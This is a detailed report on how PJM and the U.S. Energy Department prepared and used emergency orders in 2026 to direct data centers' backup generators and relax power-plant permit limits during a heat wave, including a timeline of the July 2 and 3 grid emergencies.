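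The January order authorized PJM to direct customers' generators, but PJM had to create a way to reach those customers. It drafted a procedure on January 27, the day after Wright signed the order, and sent it two days later to utilities, state regulators and generator owners with its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026). "Behind the meter" means on the customer's side of the electricity meter. The notice advised data centers to follow PJM's alerts on its phone app because the grid could pass quickly from EEA 2 to EEA 3.

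PJM kept the draft in force after the storm and began preparing it for summer. On April 9, Hatch (2026) asked in *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep* how many megawatts large customers in each zone could switch to backup generation. PJM wanted the answers by May 12, sorted into load that could switch immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or later. It also scheduled a drill of the new step for May 19.

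That day turned out to be the hottest of the May heat wave, and the real order was in force. Neither of Dajewski's June presentations mentions whether PJM held the drill or gives a result for it.

After meetings with utilities and plant owners through May, PJM wrote the procedure into Manual 13 as Attachment O. Members endorsed it on June 24, and it took effect immediately, according to the American Public Power Association. The effective date in a June draft was July 23, after the heat wave.

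The same revision created a capacity advisory, a notice that PJM can issue up to five days ahead when available generation will probably be close to what it needs. PJM's older warnings relied on temperature forecasts. Dajewski told members that shortages were now occurring on days too mild to trigger a hot or cold weather alert, and that PJM expected more of them as demand grew faster than new supply.

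Attachment O has no force by itself. It applies only if PJM requests a section 202(c) order and the department grants one.

### The steps before and after the switch

When the region as a whole is short of power, Attachment O runs as follows:

1. The day before, PJM declares an EEA 1 and notifies the Energy Department. It posts a notice that it may seek an order, so that utilities can alert their large customers.
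2. PJM applies for the order, and the department grants it.
3. On the day, PJM calls on demand response, asks the public to conserve and declares an EEA 2. It tells the department whether it expects to fall below its contingency reserve.
4. PJM uses every other source of supply, up to the "deploy all resources" action.
5. PJM issues the backup generator warning and tells the affected transmission owners how many megawatts it expects them to move.
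6. PJM issues the backup generator action. Large loads must be running on backup generation within 15 minutes.
7. PJM orders a voltage reduction.
8. PJM orders load shedding.

Under the June version of the procedure, PJM issues the load-shedding warning, and with it an EEA 3, at the same time as the backup generator action, so utilities prepare to cut off customers while the data centers are still switching to their generators. In the January draft, PJM would have waited to issue the warning until transmission owners reported that they had tried to reach the data centers, and there was no deadline for the switch.

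The 15 minutes are mainly for people to pass on the message, since the generators usually start within a minute. Dajewski justified the short limit by saying that this step comes directly before the cuts to households it is supposed to prevent. PJM's April questionnaire had no 15-minute category, so if a utility had reported 200 MW of load able to switch "within 30 minutes", PJM would not have known whether any of it could meet the final 15-minute deadline. Attachment O fixes this by having transmission owners report how many megawatts they can switch within 15 minutes.

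### Why voltage reduction comes later

PJM's plan calls for starting thousands of diesel backup generators before making a small reduction in voltage because PJM already counts on that reduction as part of its contingency reserve. Operators can reduce voltage fast enough to help cover the sudden failure of a large plant.

Suppose PJM needs 3,000 MW of contingency reserve and has exactly that, of which 1,000 MW is the expected effect of a voltage reduction. If it lowers the voltage to meet ordinary demand, it has only 2,000 MW left for a breakdown. It has met the demand but fallen below its minimum reserve, which is the condition for EEA 3. If 1,000 MW of data centers switch to their own generators instead, PJM meets the same demand and still has its full reserve. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

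In the May request, Bryson asked for the same exception. PJM would first use every tool it had except voltage reduction and the services that steady the grid's frequency. Calling backup generation a "last resort" is therefore slightly too strong, since PJM deliberately holds those measures back.

### Separate rules for overloaded lines

Attachment O has a second set of steps, in a similar order, for transmission emergencies. PJM uses them to bring a line back within its limits rather than to protect the region's reserves. It calls on demand response in the affected zones, uses the other local remedies, and issues the backup generator warning and then the action, again with a 15-minute limit.

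PJM also divides the megawatts differently on the two tracks. In a regional shortage, its control-room software calculates which zones are short and each zone's share of the shortfall, much as it does for load shedding. PJM uses all the large loads in those zones before turning to zones with a surplus. Dajewski added that PJM would try to use all available backup generation, wherever it was, before moving to the next step.

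In a transmission emergency, a customer's location relative to the overloaded line matters most. PJM uses distribution factors, which measure how much of a change in demand at one place shows up as a change in flow on a particular line:

*relief on the line = megawatts switched × distribution factor*

A data center that moves 100 MW of demand from the grid to its backup generators relieves the line by 50 MW if the factor is 0.5, but by only 5 MW if the factor is 0.05. In the second case, running the generators would hardly be worthwhile.

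This second track does not clearly fall under the January and May orders, which let PJM use backup generation just before or during an EEA 3. Under PJM's January draft, transmission emergencies would also have triggered these alerts, but PJM removed them in the June revision because NERC's standard applies them to capacity shortages. A line emergency might therefore never reach the alert level in the orders. Bryson had asked for authority that explicitly covered local emergencies and violations of the most critical transmission limits. Wright noted the request in the May order but did not change the operative wording. PJM could point to a phrase in parentheses that explains "before declaring" an EEA 3 as "before firm load interruption", meaning before anyone loses power involuntarily. That reading is reasonable, but a data center's lawyer could dispute it.

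### From PJM's control room to the customer

PJM sends the backup generator action to all transmission owners at once over its All-Call system. The transmission owners contact the distribution utilities and the load-serving entities, which are the companies that sell customers their electricity, and those companies contact the data centers. In parts of PJM's territory, different companies sell the electricity and own the local wires, so the company that has a data center's contact details may not be able to switch off its grid power.

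During Fern, transmission owners asked that messages go through the account representatives who normally deal with each large customer. That makes sense for preparations, but an account representative may not answer on a Saturday evening, and the message must pass through at least two companies within 15 minutes. PJM was aware of the problem, and Hatch listed a weekend procedure among the things to consider before summer.

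Disconnecting the data center would be more certain, because the site switches to backup power automatically when the utility opens the circuit, just as in a blackout. Bryson asked in May for an order that would "expressly allow" utilities to do this. Wright instead authorized PJM to call on utilities "to implement this order as needed" and did not mention disconnection. In its June draft of Attachment O, PJM replaced much of its own language about disconnecting large loads with language about running them on backup generation. According to a note in the draft, utilities can open some circuits by remote control but would have to send staff to others, which could easily take longer than 15 minutes.

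The gentler approach lets a data center's operators start the generators and check them before giving up grid power. If a utility cuts the supply and the generators fail, the site has only a few minutes of battery power. But the gentler approach depends on the customer's cooperation. Wright's order makes the switch compulsory once PJM directs it, yet Attachment O has no instructions for what a utility should do if a data center refuses or doesn't reply. By then PJM would already have warned utilities to prepare for load shedding.

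Exemptions could also cause delay. A data center that hosts a hospital's records or a 911 system might argue that its generators serve a critical need. In its January notice, PJM acknowledged that such cases would need "a fact-specific analysis". Utilities would have to finish that analysis before an emergency for it to be useful.

If hundreds of megawatts of data centers returned to grid power at once, the jump in demand could restart the emergency. Customers therefore have to wait for their utility to tell them to switch back, and in a transmission emergency PJM brings them back in stages.

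PJM's notices, presentations and drafts give no total for the load that could switch to backup generators. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, proposed a table in Attachment O with a figure for each transmission owner, and said it was unclear which customers counted as large loads. PJM rejected the table because it expected the figures to change with each event. It decided to treat "large loads" and "data centers" as the same thing until NERC settles on a definition, although the federal orders also cover factories and other commercial sites.

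There are sound reasons not to print a fixed number, since a data center's demand varies, generators break down, and a load whose reduction helps in a regional shortage may be in the wrong place to relieve an overloaded line. But without even a range, outsiders can't judge whether the procedure could replace a large round of load shedding or only a small one. In June, PJM was still considering how to adapt its existing tools, including a directory of small generators and batteries, to identify the backup generation at large loads.

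## June 25 to 30: PJM's requests and the Energy Department's two orders

PJM asked for the backup order on Saturday, June 27, and for the permit-limit order on Monday, June 29. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed both on June 30. The backup order let PJM make customers run their own generators just before or during an EEA 3. The permit-limit order let named power plants keep running beyond the limits in their environmental permits.

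### A forecast that kept rising

PJM recalled power plants from maintenance on June 25, the day after its members endorsed Attachment O. Early on June 26, it expected demand to peak at 157,827 MW on July 1 and 160,892 MW on July 2, the American Public Power Association reported. A day later, PJM's head of operations, Bryson, put the peaks at 159,563 MW and about 162,860 MW in his letter to Wright. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) gives a later forecast of 166,304 MW, which would have exceeded the 2006 record of 165,563 MW.

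All these figures exceeded the summer peak of about 156,400 MW that PJM had forecast in *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), a press release from May 7. The July 2 figure in Bryson's letter was 4 percent above that forecast. Bryson also wrote that the forecasts for both days exceeded the previous year's peaks. The July 2 forecast did, but the July 1 forecast of 159,563 MW was below the roughly 161,300 MW that demand had reached in June 2025.

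Wright based the backup order partly on an "abrupt, unexpected increase in demand" relative to earlier forecasts. Demand was heading above PJM's main forecast, but PJM had prepared for demand higher than that forecast. PJM's summer readiness report (2026) lists study cases with peaks of 163,300 MW and 169,100 MW, and the forecast for July 2 in Bryson's letter was slightly below the lower figure.

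An extra 4 percent of demand mattered because PJM had little spare capacity. It had about 180,200 MW of generating capacity for the summer. If demand reached 162,860 MW and outages were at the 12,800 MW that Hanson gives as the seasonal norm, about 4,500 MW would remain for reserves, before any imports or demand response. At the spring forecast of 156,400 MW, 11,000 MW would remain. These figures are rough because some plants can't produce their full rating on a summer evening. In the backup order, the Department of Energy (2026) quoted a NERC estimate that PJM's resources would exceed peak demand by 26 percent in normal summer conditions but by only 3.8 percent in extreme ones.

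Bryson told Wright that PJM might not meet its day-ahead reserve requirement and expected to declare an EEA 1. He thought the heat could cause an emergency if the region as a whole ran short of generation, or if the lines into the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia zones, where PJM expected temperatures above 100°F, reached their limits.

### What PJM asked for on June 27

Bryson asked for authority to direct backup generation "at large loads" as a last resort before or during an EEA 3. He wanted an answer by noon on June 30 so the authority could start at 11:59 that night and last through July 3. If large customers switched to their own generators, he wrote, PJM might be able to "avoid residential load shed".

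In a footnote, Bryson defined large loads to include data centers and other industrial and commercial sites with a peak of at least 50 MW "at each delivery point", meaning each place where the site connects to the grid. He said he was defining the term so that customers who might have to switch would have enough notice.

Bryson defined large loads "to include, but not be limited to" sites that met the 50 MW threshold, so smaller customers could also be covered. The definition could also miss some larger ones. If the threshold applies separately at each connection, a campus that draws 40 MW through each of two connections falls below it, although the campus uses 80 MW in all. Bryson noted that PJM was still working on a general definition and might change the number in later requests.

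PJM also asked Wright to say that utilities could take "lawful actions" to carry out the order, including disconnecting large loads from the grid. It had asked for similar wording in May, but Wright had left it out of that order. Bryson also asked that the order apply despite any environmental limits in federal, state or local law. Section 202(c) already protects owners who comply with an order, but an explicit statement would have given hesitant data center operators more assurance.

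Finally, Bryson asked for authority to cover local emergencies, such as one confined to the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia zones. His request also covered violations of an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, a cap on power flows that operators set where an overload could start widespread outages.

Before Wright answered, the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, warned in *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) that emergency orders to run highly polluting generators were likely to become normal as data centers multiplied. It also noted that PJM had posted the request on its website and then taken it down. The center described this as the third time in 2026 that backup generation "will be directed to run" in PJM's territory. It was the third time PJM had sought the authority, but PJM had not directed any generators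 to run under the January and May orders.

### The backup order from paragraph A to paragraph J

Wright found that an emergency existed in PJM's region from June 29 through July 3. He then set out the terms in ten lettered paragraphs.

Under Paragraph A, the order's main grant of authority, PJM may work with transmission owners and local distribution utilities to direct backup generation to run as a last resort, either before it declares an EEA 3 or during one. The equipment can be a standby generator, a battery or something else, whether or not it can feed the grid. The order doesn't require PJM to use this authority. Wright called the order "another tool", and it falls between the voluntary public appeals and involuntary load shedding that NERC's emergency standard already provides for.

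Paragraph B of the order "requires the operation of the backup generation resources described in paragraph A". The duty to run begins when PJM gives the direction, because paragraph A leaves the decision to PJM and paragraph D limits running to the times PJM sets. Read alone, paragraph B could mean that every backup generator in the region had to start at 11:59 p.m. on June 30 and run for 72 hours, longer than the fuel in many data centers' tanks would last. Once the emergency is over, paragraph B allows owners time to shut down in an orderly way.

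Paragraph C exempts any generator that serves "a critical reliability or backup need". It lists defense, homeland security, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 centers, water and wastewater plants, and natural gas pipelines and gathering systems. A hospital that ran its generators to help the grid would burn fuel it might need hours later in an outage, and trouble at a gas pipeline could cut off fuel to power plants. The exemption also covers "other similar facilities", but the order gives no test for similarity and no procedure for settling disagreements.

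Paragraphs D and E contain the environmental conditions. Paragraph D allows generators to run only at the times and within the parameters that PJM determines. Paragraph E still requires owners to meet "ancillary environmental requirements", such as monitoring and record-keeping, as far as they can in an emergency. Neither paragraph caps total hours or emissions. PJM could call on batteries and cleaner engines before older diesels, but neither paragraph requires it to.

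Under paragraph F, if PJM directs any generators to run, it must notify the Energy Department by the next day and list them. The department can ask for more information, including on environmental effects. The requirement covers only generators that PJM directs under the order, so PJM would not have to report which customers ran generators under demand response contracts, as some did in July.

Under paragraph G, companies file any necessary rate changes with FERC and can recover their costs under section 202(c). The paragraph leaves open whether customers across PJM's territory would pay, or only those in the zones that were short of power.

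Paragraph H restores the ordinary rules when the order expires. Paragraph I repeats the rule from January that backup generators subject to the order do not count as capacity resources.

Paragraph J puts the order in effect from 11:59 p.m. on June 30 to 11:59 p.m. on July 3, as PJM had requested, and requires PJM to seek any renewal before the order expires. Wright dated the emergency from June 29, but the order was not yet in effect that evening, when PJM briefly ran short of reserves.

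### Where the order differs from the request

Wright granted the core of PJM's request, on the dates PJM sought, but the ordering paragraphs differ from Bryson's letter in several other ways.

| Subject | PJM's request | Ordering paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Data centers and other large sites, with a 50 MW threshold | Backup generation of any size, except where it serves a critical need |
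| Trigger | Just before or during a regional or local EEA 3, or a violation of a critical transmission limit | Just before or during an EEA 3 |
| Utilities' role | Lawful steps to carry out the order, including disconnection | "Collaboration" with PJM |
| Environmental limits | No obstacle to running backup generation | Running only as PJM directs, with monitoring and records as far as feasible |

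Paragraph A has no megawatt threshold and does not mention data centers or large loads. Wright used those terms only in the background and findings, where he described the purpose as deploying backup generation at data centers and at "other large load industrial and commercial customer sites". A court would probably take that purpose into account, but the text of paragraph A alone would have allowed PJM to direct a supermarket to run its generator. In practice, PJM was limited by its own procedure, Attachment O, which applies only to large loads and which PJM can revise.

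Wright quoted the request for disconnection when he summarized PJM's letter, but left it out of the ordering paragraphs. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for the backup order describes a broader power, under which PJM may call on utilities "to implement this order as needed". If a data center refused to switch to its backup generators, a utility could argue that disconnecting it was "needed". If that crashed the data center's servers, the data center could reply that PJM had asked for this power and Wright had chosen not to state it in the order. Hanson summarizes the order as authority to have transmission owners "curtail supply" to data centers as a last resort, which is closer to what PJM requested than to what Wright wrote.

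The missing reference to transmission limits mattered more in practice in July, because both of PJM's backup generator warnings concerned transmission. As under the May order, PJM would have had to rely on a disputable reading of "before firm load interruption" in paragraph A.

Under the backup order, owners would have had to rely mainly on the statute for protection from environmental limits. In the permit-limit order, Wright stated that emissions, running hours and fuel use under the order would not count toward limits that plants must meet over 30 days or 12 months. The backup order has no such sentence. If a data center's permit allowed 100 hours of running a year and PJM directed it to run for 20, the owner would have had a good argument that it still had all 100 hours left, but would have had to base that argument on the statute.

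### The permit-limit order

Some power plants were also close to the limits in their permits. In his letter of June 29, Bryson warned Wright that some had "little remaining run time" and would have to stop unless they got relief. He listed limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia, wastewater and the amount of fuel a plant may burn. PJM asked to keep plants running through the peaks on July 1 and 2, and Bryson argued that their output would reduce the need to cut off customers.

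PJM's *Exhibit A* (2026), the list of plants covered by the order, shows how varied these limits were. By the afternoon of July 1 it had more than 80 entries:

- A 984 MW gas plant in Conowingo, Maryland, faced short-term limits on nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, which can restrict how hard a plant runs in a particular hour.
- Two groups of small diesel generators in western Pennsylvania, of about 11 MW each, had a cap on their operating hours over any 12 months.
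- The Sandy Ridge wind farm in Tyrone, Pennsylvania, had a restriction to protect birds and bats. Rules of this kind keep turbines from spinning until the wind reaches a set speed.

A 12-month limit on operating hours can force a plant to shut down when the grid needs its power. For example, a generator that may run for 1,000 hours in any 12 months might have already run for 980. Without relief, it would have to shut down after 20 more hours, perhaps on the second afternoon of a heat wave. Under the permit-limit order, it could run for 60 hours if PJM needed it, and none of those hours would count toward the 1,000. The plant would still pollute during those hours, and it would not have to run less later in the year to make up for it.

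Bryson wanted the order to cover every generating unit in PJM's region. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026) covered only listed units, but PJM could add more by sending the department a written notice. The narrower wording meant little more than extra paperwork for PJM, because the order also covered hours an added unit had run before the notice. The department could reject a unit, but the rejection took effect only when the department notified PJM.

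In paragraph A of this order, Wright directed PJM to dispatch the listed plants "only as needed to maintain reliability". PJM had to report each day which plants had relied on the order. As with the backup order, the plants had to keep up their monitoring and records as far as practicable.

Bryson's letter refers to a single unit on the list, but the list grew quickly. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for the permit-limit order records updates on June 30, July 1 and July 2, and two more after the department extended the order on July 2. The order eventually covered 594 units at 51 plants, with a combined capacity of about 20.4 gigawatts, according to Dajewski. That is about 11 percent of PJM's summer generating capacity.

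The order added only the power that these plants could not produce within their permit limits. That was less than 20.4 gigawatts, because many of the plants could have run within their permits anyway. PJM used the order, and 94 of the 594 units ran above a permit limit.

PJM's list also showed the public which power plants had relief, where they were and which rules they might break. There is no comparable list for the backup order. Bryson had allowed for the Energy Department to identify sites with backup generators, but Wright named none, and PJM had to produce a list only if it directed generators to run.

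### How press accounts described the orders

The Energy Department's announcement, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), says that the permit-limit order "directs" PJM to dispatch specified units, while the backup order "authorizes" PJM to direct backup generation as a last resort.

News reports were less consistent, partly because some covered only one of the orders. Anil (2026) reported for Reuters on June 30 that the department had declared an emergency. The report, *US Issues Emergency Order For PJM Interconnection As Heatwave Looms*, described the permit-limit order but did not mention data centers.

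Other accounts made the backup order sound like an immediate command, including the July 3 headline *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). By then Wright had told PJM that it could require data centers to switch to backup generators, and PJM had warned utilities that it might, but neither had told data centers to switch. PJM lists no backup generator action in its log for July.

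Under the order, PJM decided when data centers had to run their backup generators. A data center could not invoke the order to start its generators whenever it liked, and it had no right to refuse if PJM directed it to run them. *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) described the order on July 7 as "allowing data centers to run on emergency backup power". This is partly right, because the order would have protected owners who exceeded their permits at PJM's direction, but it leaves out the obligation to comply.

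Wright's wording made both mistakes easy. He used "authorized" in paragraph A and "requires" in paragraph B, and the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the July 3 extension, opens with "I direct PJM and backup generation resources". The verbs are consistent because Wright authorized PJM to act and required customers to obey if it did.

The Energy Mag correctly reported on July 1 that the Energy Department had authorized PJM "to require" data centers and other large users to run backup power. It also attributed the 50 MW threshold to PJM's request, not the order.

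## July 1 to 7: the emergency steps PJM took

PJM never made data centers switch to their own generators during the heat wave. It issued backup generator warnings on the evenings of July 2 and July 3, but no backup generator action. It also declared a level 2 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 2) on both days, but never declared an EEA 3. PJM spokesperson Jeffrey Shields confirmed in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) that PJM had not used its authority to require the switch.

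July 1, the first full day under the backup order, was calmer. Demand peaked at about 161,600 MW, according to Dajewski, and PJM met it without calling on demand response. Reserves fell short several times between 7:59 and 9:05 p.m. PJM attributes the shortages to a faster-than-expected drop in solar output and to many transmission limits, much the same combination as on June 29.

### July 2, hour by hour

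The times below come from PJM's log, except for the 4:45 p.m. call and the 5:55 p.m. peak, which appear in a presentation by Baker.

| Time | What PJM did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Called pre-emergency demand response sites that get two hours' notice | Whole region |
| 12:30 p.m. | Called pre-emergency sites that get one hour's notice | Whole region |
| 3:45 p.m. | Called pre-emergency sites that get 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones |
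| 4:45 p.m. | Called the remaining 30-minute sites | Western zones |
| 4:49 p.m. | Told plants and utilities to support voltage on high-voltage lines | Whole region |
| 5:00 p.m. | Declared EEA 2 and called emergency demand response | Whole region |
| 5:18 p.m. | Ordered maximum generation | Mid-Atlantic and southern regions |
| 5:32 p.m. | Issued the backup generator warning | Mid-Atlantic and southern regions |
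| 5:36 p.m. | Deployed all resources | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones |
| 5:55 p.m. | Served the day's highest demand, 162,713 MW | Whole region |
| 8:20 p.m. | Lifted the backup generator warning | Mid-Atlantic and southern regions |
| 8:30 p.m. | Ended the "deploy all resources" action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones |
| 8:40 p.m. | Ended maximum generation | Mid-Atlantic and southern regions |
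| 9:00 p.m. | Released emergency demand response | Whole region |
| 9:30 p.m. | Released pre-emergency demand response | Whole region |

PJM staggered the first two calls so that both groups had to cut their use by 1:30 p.m. That was too late to help with the day's first problem, at 11:45 a.m., when some generating units tripped (shut down automatically) and PJM was short of reserves for about ten minutes.

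The morning shortage is hard to reconcile with the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's calculation that reserves stayed at least 55 percent above the requirement throughout the day. However, the association counted operating reserves, and PJM may have run short only of the faster kinds.

More generators tripped around 5 p.m., as demand approached its peak. AsiaOne's *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs as electricity use nears record* (2026) describes a sharp and sudden loss of generation that forced PJM to call on expensive standby plants. PJM then took four emergency steps in 36 minutes.

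PJM first called on the customers' generators enrolled as emergency demand response. Those with 30 minutes' notice had to respond by 5:30, and those with an hour had until 6:00, just after the peak. At 5:18 PJM told power plants in the eastern part of its territory to raise their output to the emergency maximum. It logged this step as a "capacity emergency", a shortage of power, and the next two under "transmission security". Dispatchers were therefore dealing with too little generation and overloaded lines at the same time.

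The 5:32 backup generator warning covered a much larger area than the three zones where the lines were overloaded, since PJM's Mid-Atlantic region also includes New Jersey, Delaware and much of Pennsylvania. The warning shouldn't have surprised the utilities, because PJM had posted a notice on June 29 that it was seeking the order. The notice was meant to give them time to contact their large customers.

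Four minutes later, PJM deployed all resources in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones. In Attachment O's sequence for a regional shortage, this step comes before the backup generator warning, but dispatchers can change the order. PJM also told utilities to consider asking the public to save power.

### Why the evening was so tight

At the July 2 peak, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service, up from 14,856 MW at the previous day's peak. Outages on the ten highest summer peak days of the past three years averaged 12,800 MW, according to S&P Global's July 10 report on PJM's account of the heat wave. The July 2 total was more than 40 percent above that average.

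Demand had also risen more than the metered peaks show. PJM served only about 1,100 MW more at the July 2 peak than at the July 1 peak, but it estimates that without demand response the July 2 peak would have been about 168,200 MW, or 6,600 MW more than on July 1. Together, the higher demand and the lost generation left PJM roughly 10,000 MW worse off than a day earlier. If demand response delivered the expected 6,100 MW, it covered about 60 percent of that shortfall.

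Under the permit-limit order, units with a combined capacity of about 3,250 MW exceeded their permit limits at some point during the heat wave, though not all of them did so at the July 2 peak. Dajewski told PJM's members that PJM had used every available generator that day.

The grid remained under strain after demand peaked because falling solar output kept net load rising. This helps explain why PJM kept the backup generator warning in force for almost two and a half hours after the peak.

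### Full lines into Washington and Virginia

Power from the west reaches the Washington area partly through the AP South interface, a group of high-voltage lines running from West Virginia toward Maryland and northern Virginia. In early July the flow reached PJM's cap, and PJM had to cancel some power trades that added to the flow. It used a procedure called transmission loading relief and went as far as level 5A, which lets operators cut even firm deliveries, those with the highest priority on the lines.

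PJM consequently cut both exports and imports during the heat wave. Dajewski's figures add up to about 26,500 megawatt-hours of canceled exports and 13,400 of canceled imports. A megawatt-hour is the energy that one megawatt supplies in an hour. Canceling exports kept power in the region. PJM canceled imports despite the shortage because power bought from the Midwest arrives on the western side of the bottleneck and adds to the flow across it. Transmission loading relief accounted for about 12,200 megawatt-hours of the canceled imports.

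PJM still took power from its neighbors. At 1:50 p.m. on July 2, it was importing 1,352 MW from the Midwest's grid operator, though it had been scheduled to export 1,134 MW, according to S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand as temps reach 100 F* (2026). Imports from New York were about 700 MW, close to schedule. But New York had issued an alert that day over declining reserves, and New England's operator expected "exceptionally tight operating conditions" in the evening, so PJM could not count on much more help from the northeast.

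Smaller lines and transformers inside Virginia were also near their limits. When the failure of one piece of equipment would overload another, PJM issues a "post-contingency local load relief warning". The warning tells the utility which equipment is at risk and what could relieve it after such a failure. PJM logged 28 of these warnings starting on July 2, half of them in Dominion's zone. For all 14 of those, PJM noted that no generation or switching was available, which left cutting demand as the remedy. Six of the 14 came between 5:00 and 5:27 p.m., just before the backup generator warning.

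These warnings are common in hot weather and do not mean that customers have lost power. PJM issued more than 100 in July. The cluster in Virginia shows why PJM was interested in data centers there. A large customer that switched to its own generators could relieve both the local equipment and the lines from the west.

### July 3: less demand, but in the wrong place

The next day PJM acted earlier, calling pre-emergency demand response at 11:00 a.m. and 1:00 p.m. It then declared an EEA 2 and called the emergency group at 2:00 p.m. Even the slowest sites had to respond by 4:00 p.m., three hours earlier than on July 2. PJM did this to build up reserves for the evening, according to the American Public Power Association.

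Dajewski's figures, which appear to include the effect of demand response on both days, put the July 3 regional peak at about 159,400 MW, almost 9,000 MW below July 2. Chicago's high fell from 94°F to 86°F, but Washington's rose from 101°F to 102°F and Richmond's from 96°F to 98°F. *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an analysis by Grid Status, a company that tracks grid data, describes disproportionate air conditioning demand in the Mid-Atlantic and the South that Friday.

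Cooler weather in Chicago frees up power in Illinois, but that power still has to reach Virginia over transmission lines. Generation outages had also barely fallen, and stood at 18,071 MW.

At 5:03 p.m. PJM ordered maximum generation in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones, this time for transmission reasons. At 5:20 it warned that a failure elsewhere could overload a major line between two Dominion substations, Bristers and Ox. At 5:22 it issued another local warning in Dominion's zone and the second backup generator warning, which covered only that zone. PJM lifted the backup generator warning and ended maximum generation at 7:50 p.m., then released the last demand response sites at 9:00.

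### How close PJM came to ordering the switch

On July 3 PJM's chief operating officer asked Energy Secretary Wright to extend the backup order. Bresler (2026), in *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33*, wrote that PJM had been "close to having to trigger" the backup generator action the previous evening "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen". A contingency is the sudden failure of a power plant, a line or other equipment. The Department of Energy cites the letter in its extension order but leaves out the contingencies, writing that conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to direct the generators.

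According to Bresler, PJM could manage with the equipment it had but might have needed the data centers' generators if more of it had failed. The department's wording implies that existing conditions alone were almost enough to make the generators necessary. PJM's log fits Bresler's account better, since PJM never declared an EEA 3 and the local warnings in Virginia all concerned what would happen after a failure.

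Bresler's version is still worrying because generators had already tripped twice that day, so another failure was realistic. But he was writing to justify an extension, and he didn't identify the contingencies in his letter or say whether one would have been enough. PJM had described its position in May in similar terms. Operators always plan for such failures, but a response that might have included data centers' generators was unusual.

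### The extension to July 7

Wright granted the extension on July 3, before the original order expired at 11:59 p.m. He kept the main terms and moved the expiry to 11:59 p.m. on July 7, a day later than Bresler had requested. He didn't explain the extra day in the order. Some accounts, including S&P Global's, give July 6 as the end date.

The order also misquotes PJM's forecast for Saturday, July 4, as "approximately 140,000 MW", while Bresler's letter gives 148,725 MW. The figure for Sunday, 140,153 MW, is the same in both documents. Bresler expected Saturday's peak to be about 14,000 MW below the July 2 level, but the order implies a drop of almost 23,000 MW. The mistake made the department's case for an emergency look weaker than it did in PJM's letter.

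Bresler also cited the strain that prolonged heat puts on equipment. PJM had already coordinated several emergency transmission repairs around midnight, when demand was lower.

The weekend was easier than PJM had expected. Thunderstorms brought cooler weather, and demand on July 4 was more than 3 percent below PJM's forecast from the evening before. PJM had told the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones that it might call demand response that day, but it did not. PJM also had a geomagnetic storm warning in effect from early July 4 until the next morning. Such storms can drive stray currents through transformers, but PJM's log records no emergency action as a result.

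On July 5 PJM ran short of primary reserve between 5:40 and 5:55 p.m., after solar output fell by about 2,400 MW in 25 minutes. The shortage supports the case for keeping some emergency authority through the weekend, although its immediate cause was a loss of sunshine rather than the overworked equipment Bresler had described. PJM issued no backup generator warning after July 3, and the extended order expired unused.

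### Prices and power cuts

The shortage raised power prices. At PJM's Western Hub, a major trading point, power bought a day ahead for the peak hours of July 2 cost $479.27 per megawatt-hour, a summer record. Prices were higher behind the bottleneck, where the real-time price in Dominion's zone had reached $989.60 by early afternoon on July 2. AsiaOne reported prices above $2,500 in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion area that week, compared with about $40 when the grid is not under stress.

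AsiaOne attributed the surge mostly to congested lines. PJM's price at each location reflects the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. If the lines are full, cheap power in Ohio can't meet extra demand in Virginia, so a costlier plant on the Virginia side sets the local price. Across PJM, the average price for July was $102 per megawatt-hour, up from $59 a year earlier, according to PJM's *Markets Report* (2026). That average also includes a second heat wave mid-month.

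PJM did not cut off any customers to protect the regional grid. Storrow reported local outages in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin, including in New York City, which is outside PJM's territory. There, the utility Consolidated Edison shut off power to 9,800 customers because of the extreme heat, he reported. PJM's statement that service "was not impacted" probably refers to its own emergency steps, since local equipment can fail in a heat wave even when the region has enough power.

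### Did data centers run their generators anyway?

Some data centers may have run their generators under demand response contracts, but PJM has not published figures that show whether they did. The emergency demand response that PJM called on both days consists of customers' own generators, which can belong to factories, hospitals and other businesses as well as data centers. Baker's presentation does not break down the participants by type of customer.

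It also doesn't show how much power these generators replaced. Baker gives totals of about 6,113 MW for July 2 and 5,037 MW for July 3, but these cover all demand response, including customers who used less. They are also the reductions that curtailment service providers told PJM to expect. The providers had until September 14 to submit the meter data for checking their performance.

Data centers could also have switched to backup generators without a contract or an order. Grid Status mentions "voluntary load reductions" on July 2 in addition to demand response, but does not say who made them. Some operators may have started their generators after the backup generator warning to be ready. If so, PJM had not directed the generators to run, so the backup order would not have excused a permit violation or required PJM to report them.

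## Whether the July 2 peak broke the 2006 record

PJM served less power at its peak on July 2, 2026, than at its record peak of 165,563 MW on August 2, 2006. It estimates that demand would have passed the record if customers had not been paid to cut their use. That estimate is preliminary and only 0.7 percent above the comparable figure for 2006, so the final meter data could put it below that figure.

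### A near miss or a record

PJM published two peak figures for July 2. The metered peak, the highest demand it served, was 162,713 MW at 5:55 p.m., which is 2,850 MW below the 2006 record. The unrestricted peak, which includes the demand that PJM estimates demand response removed, was 168,158 MW for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m., or 2,595 MW above the record.

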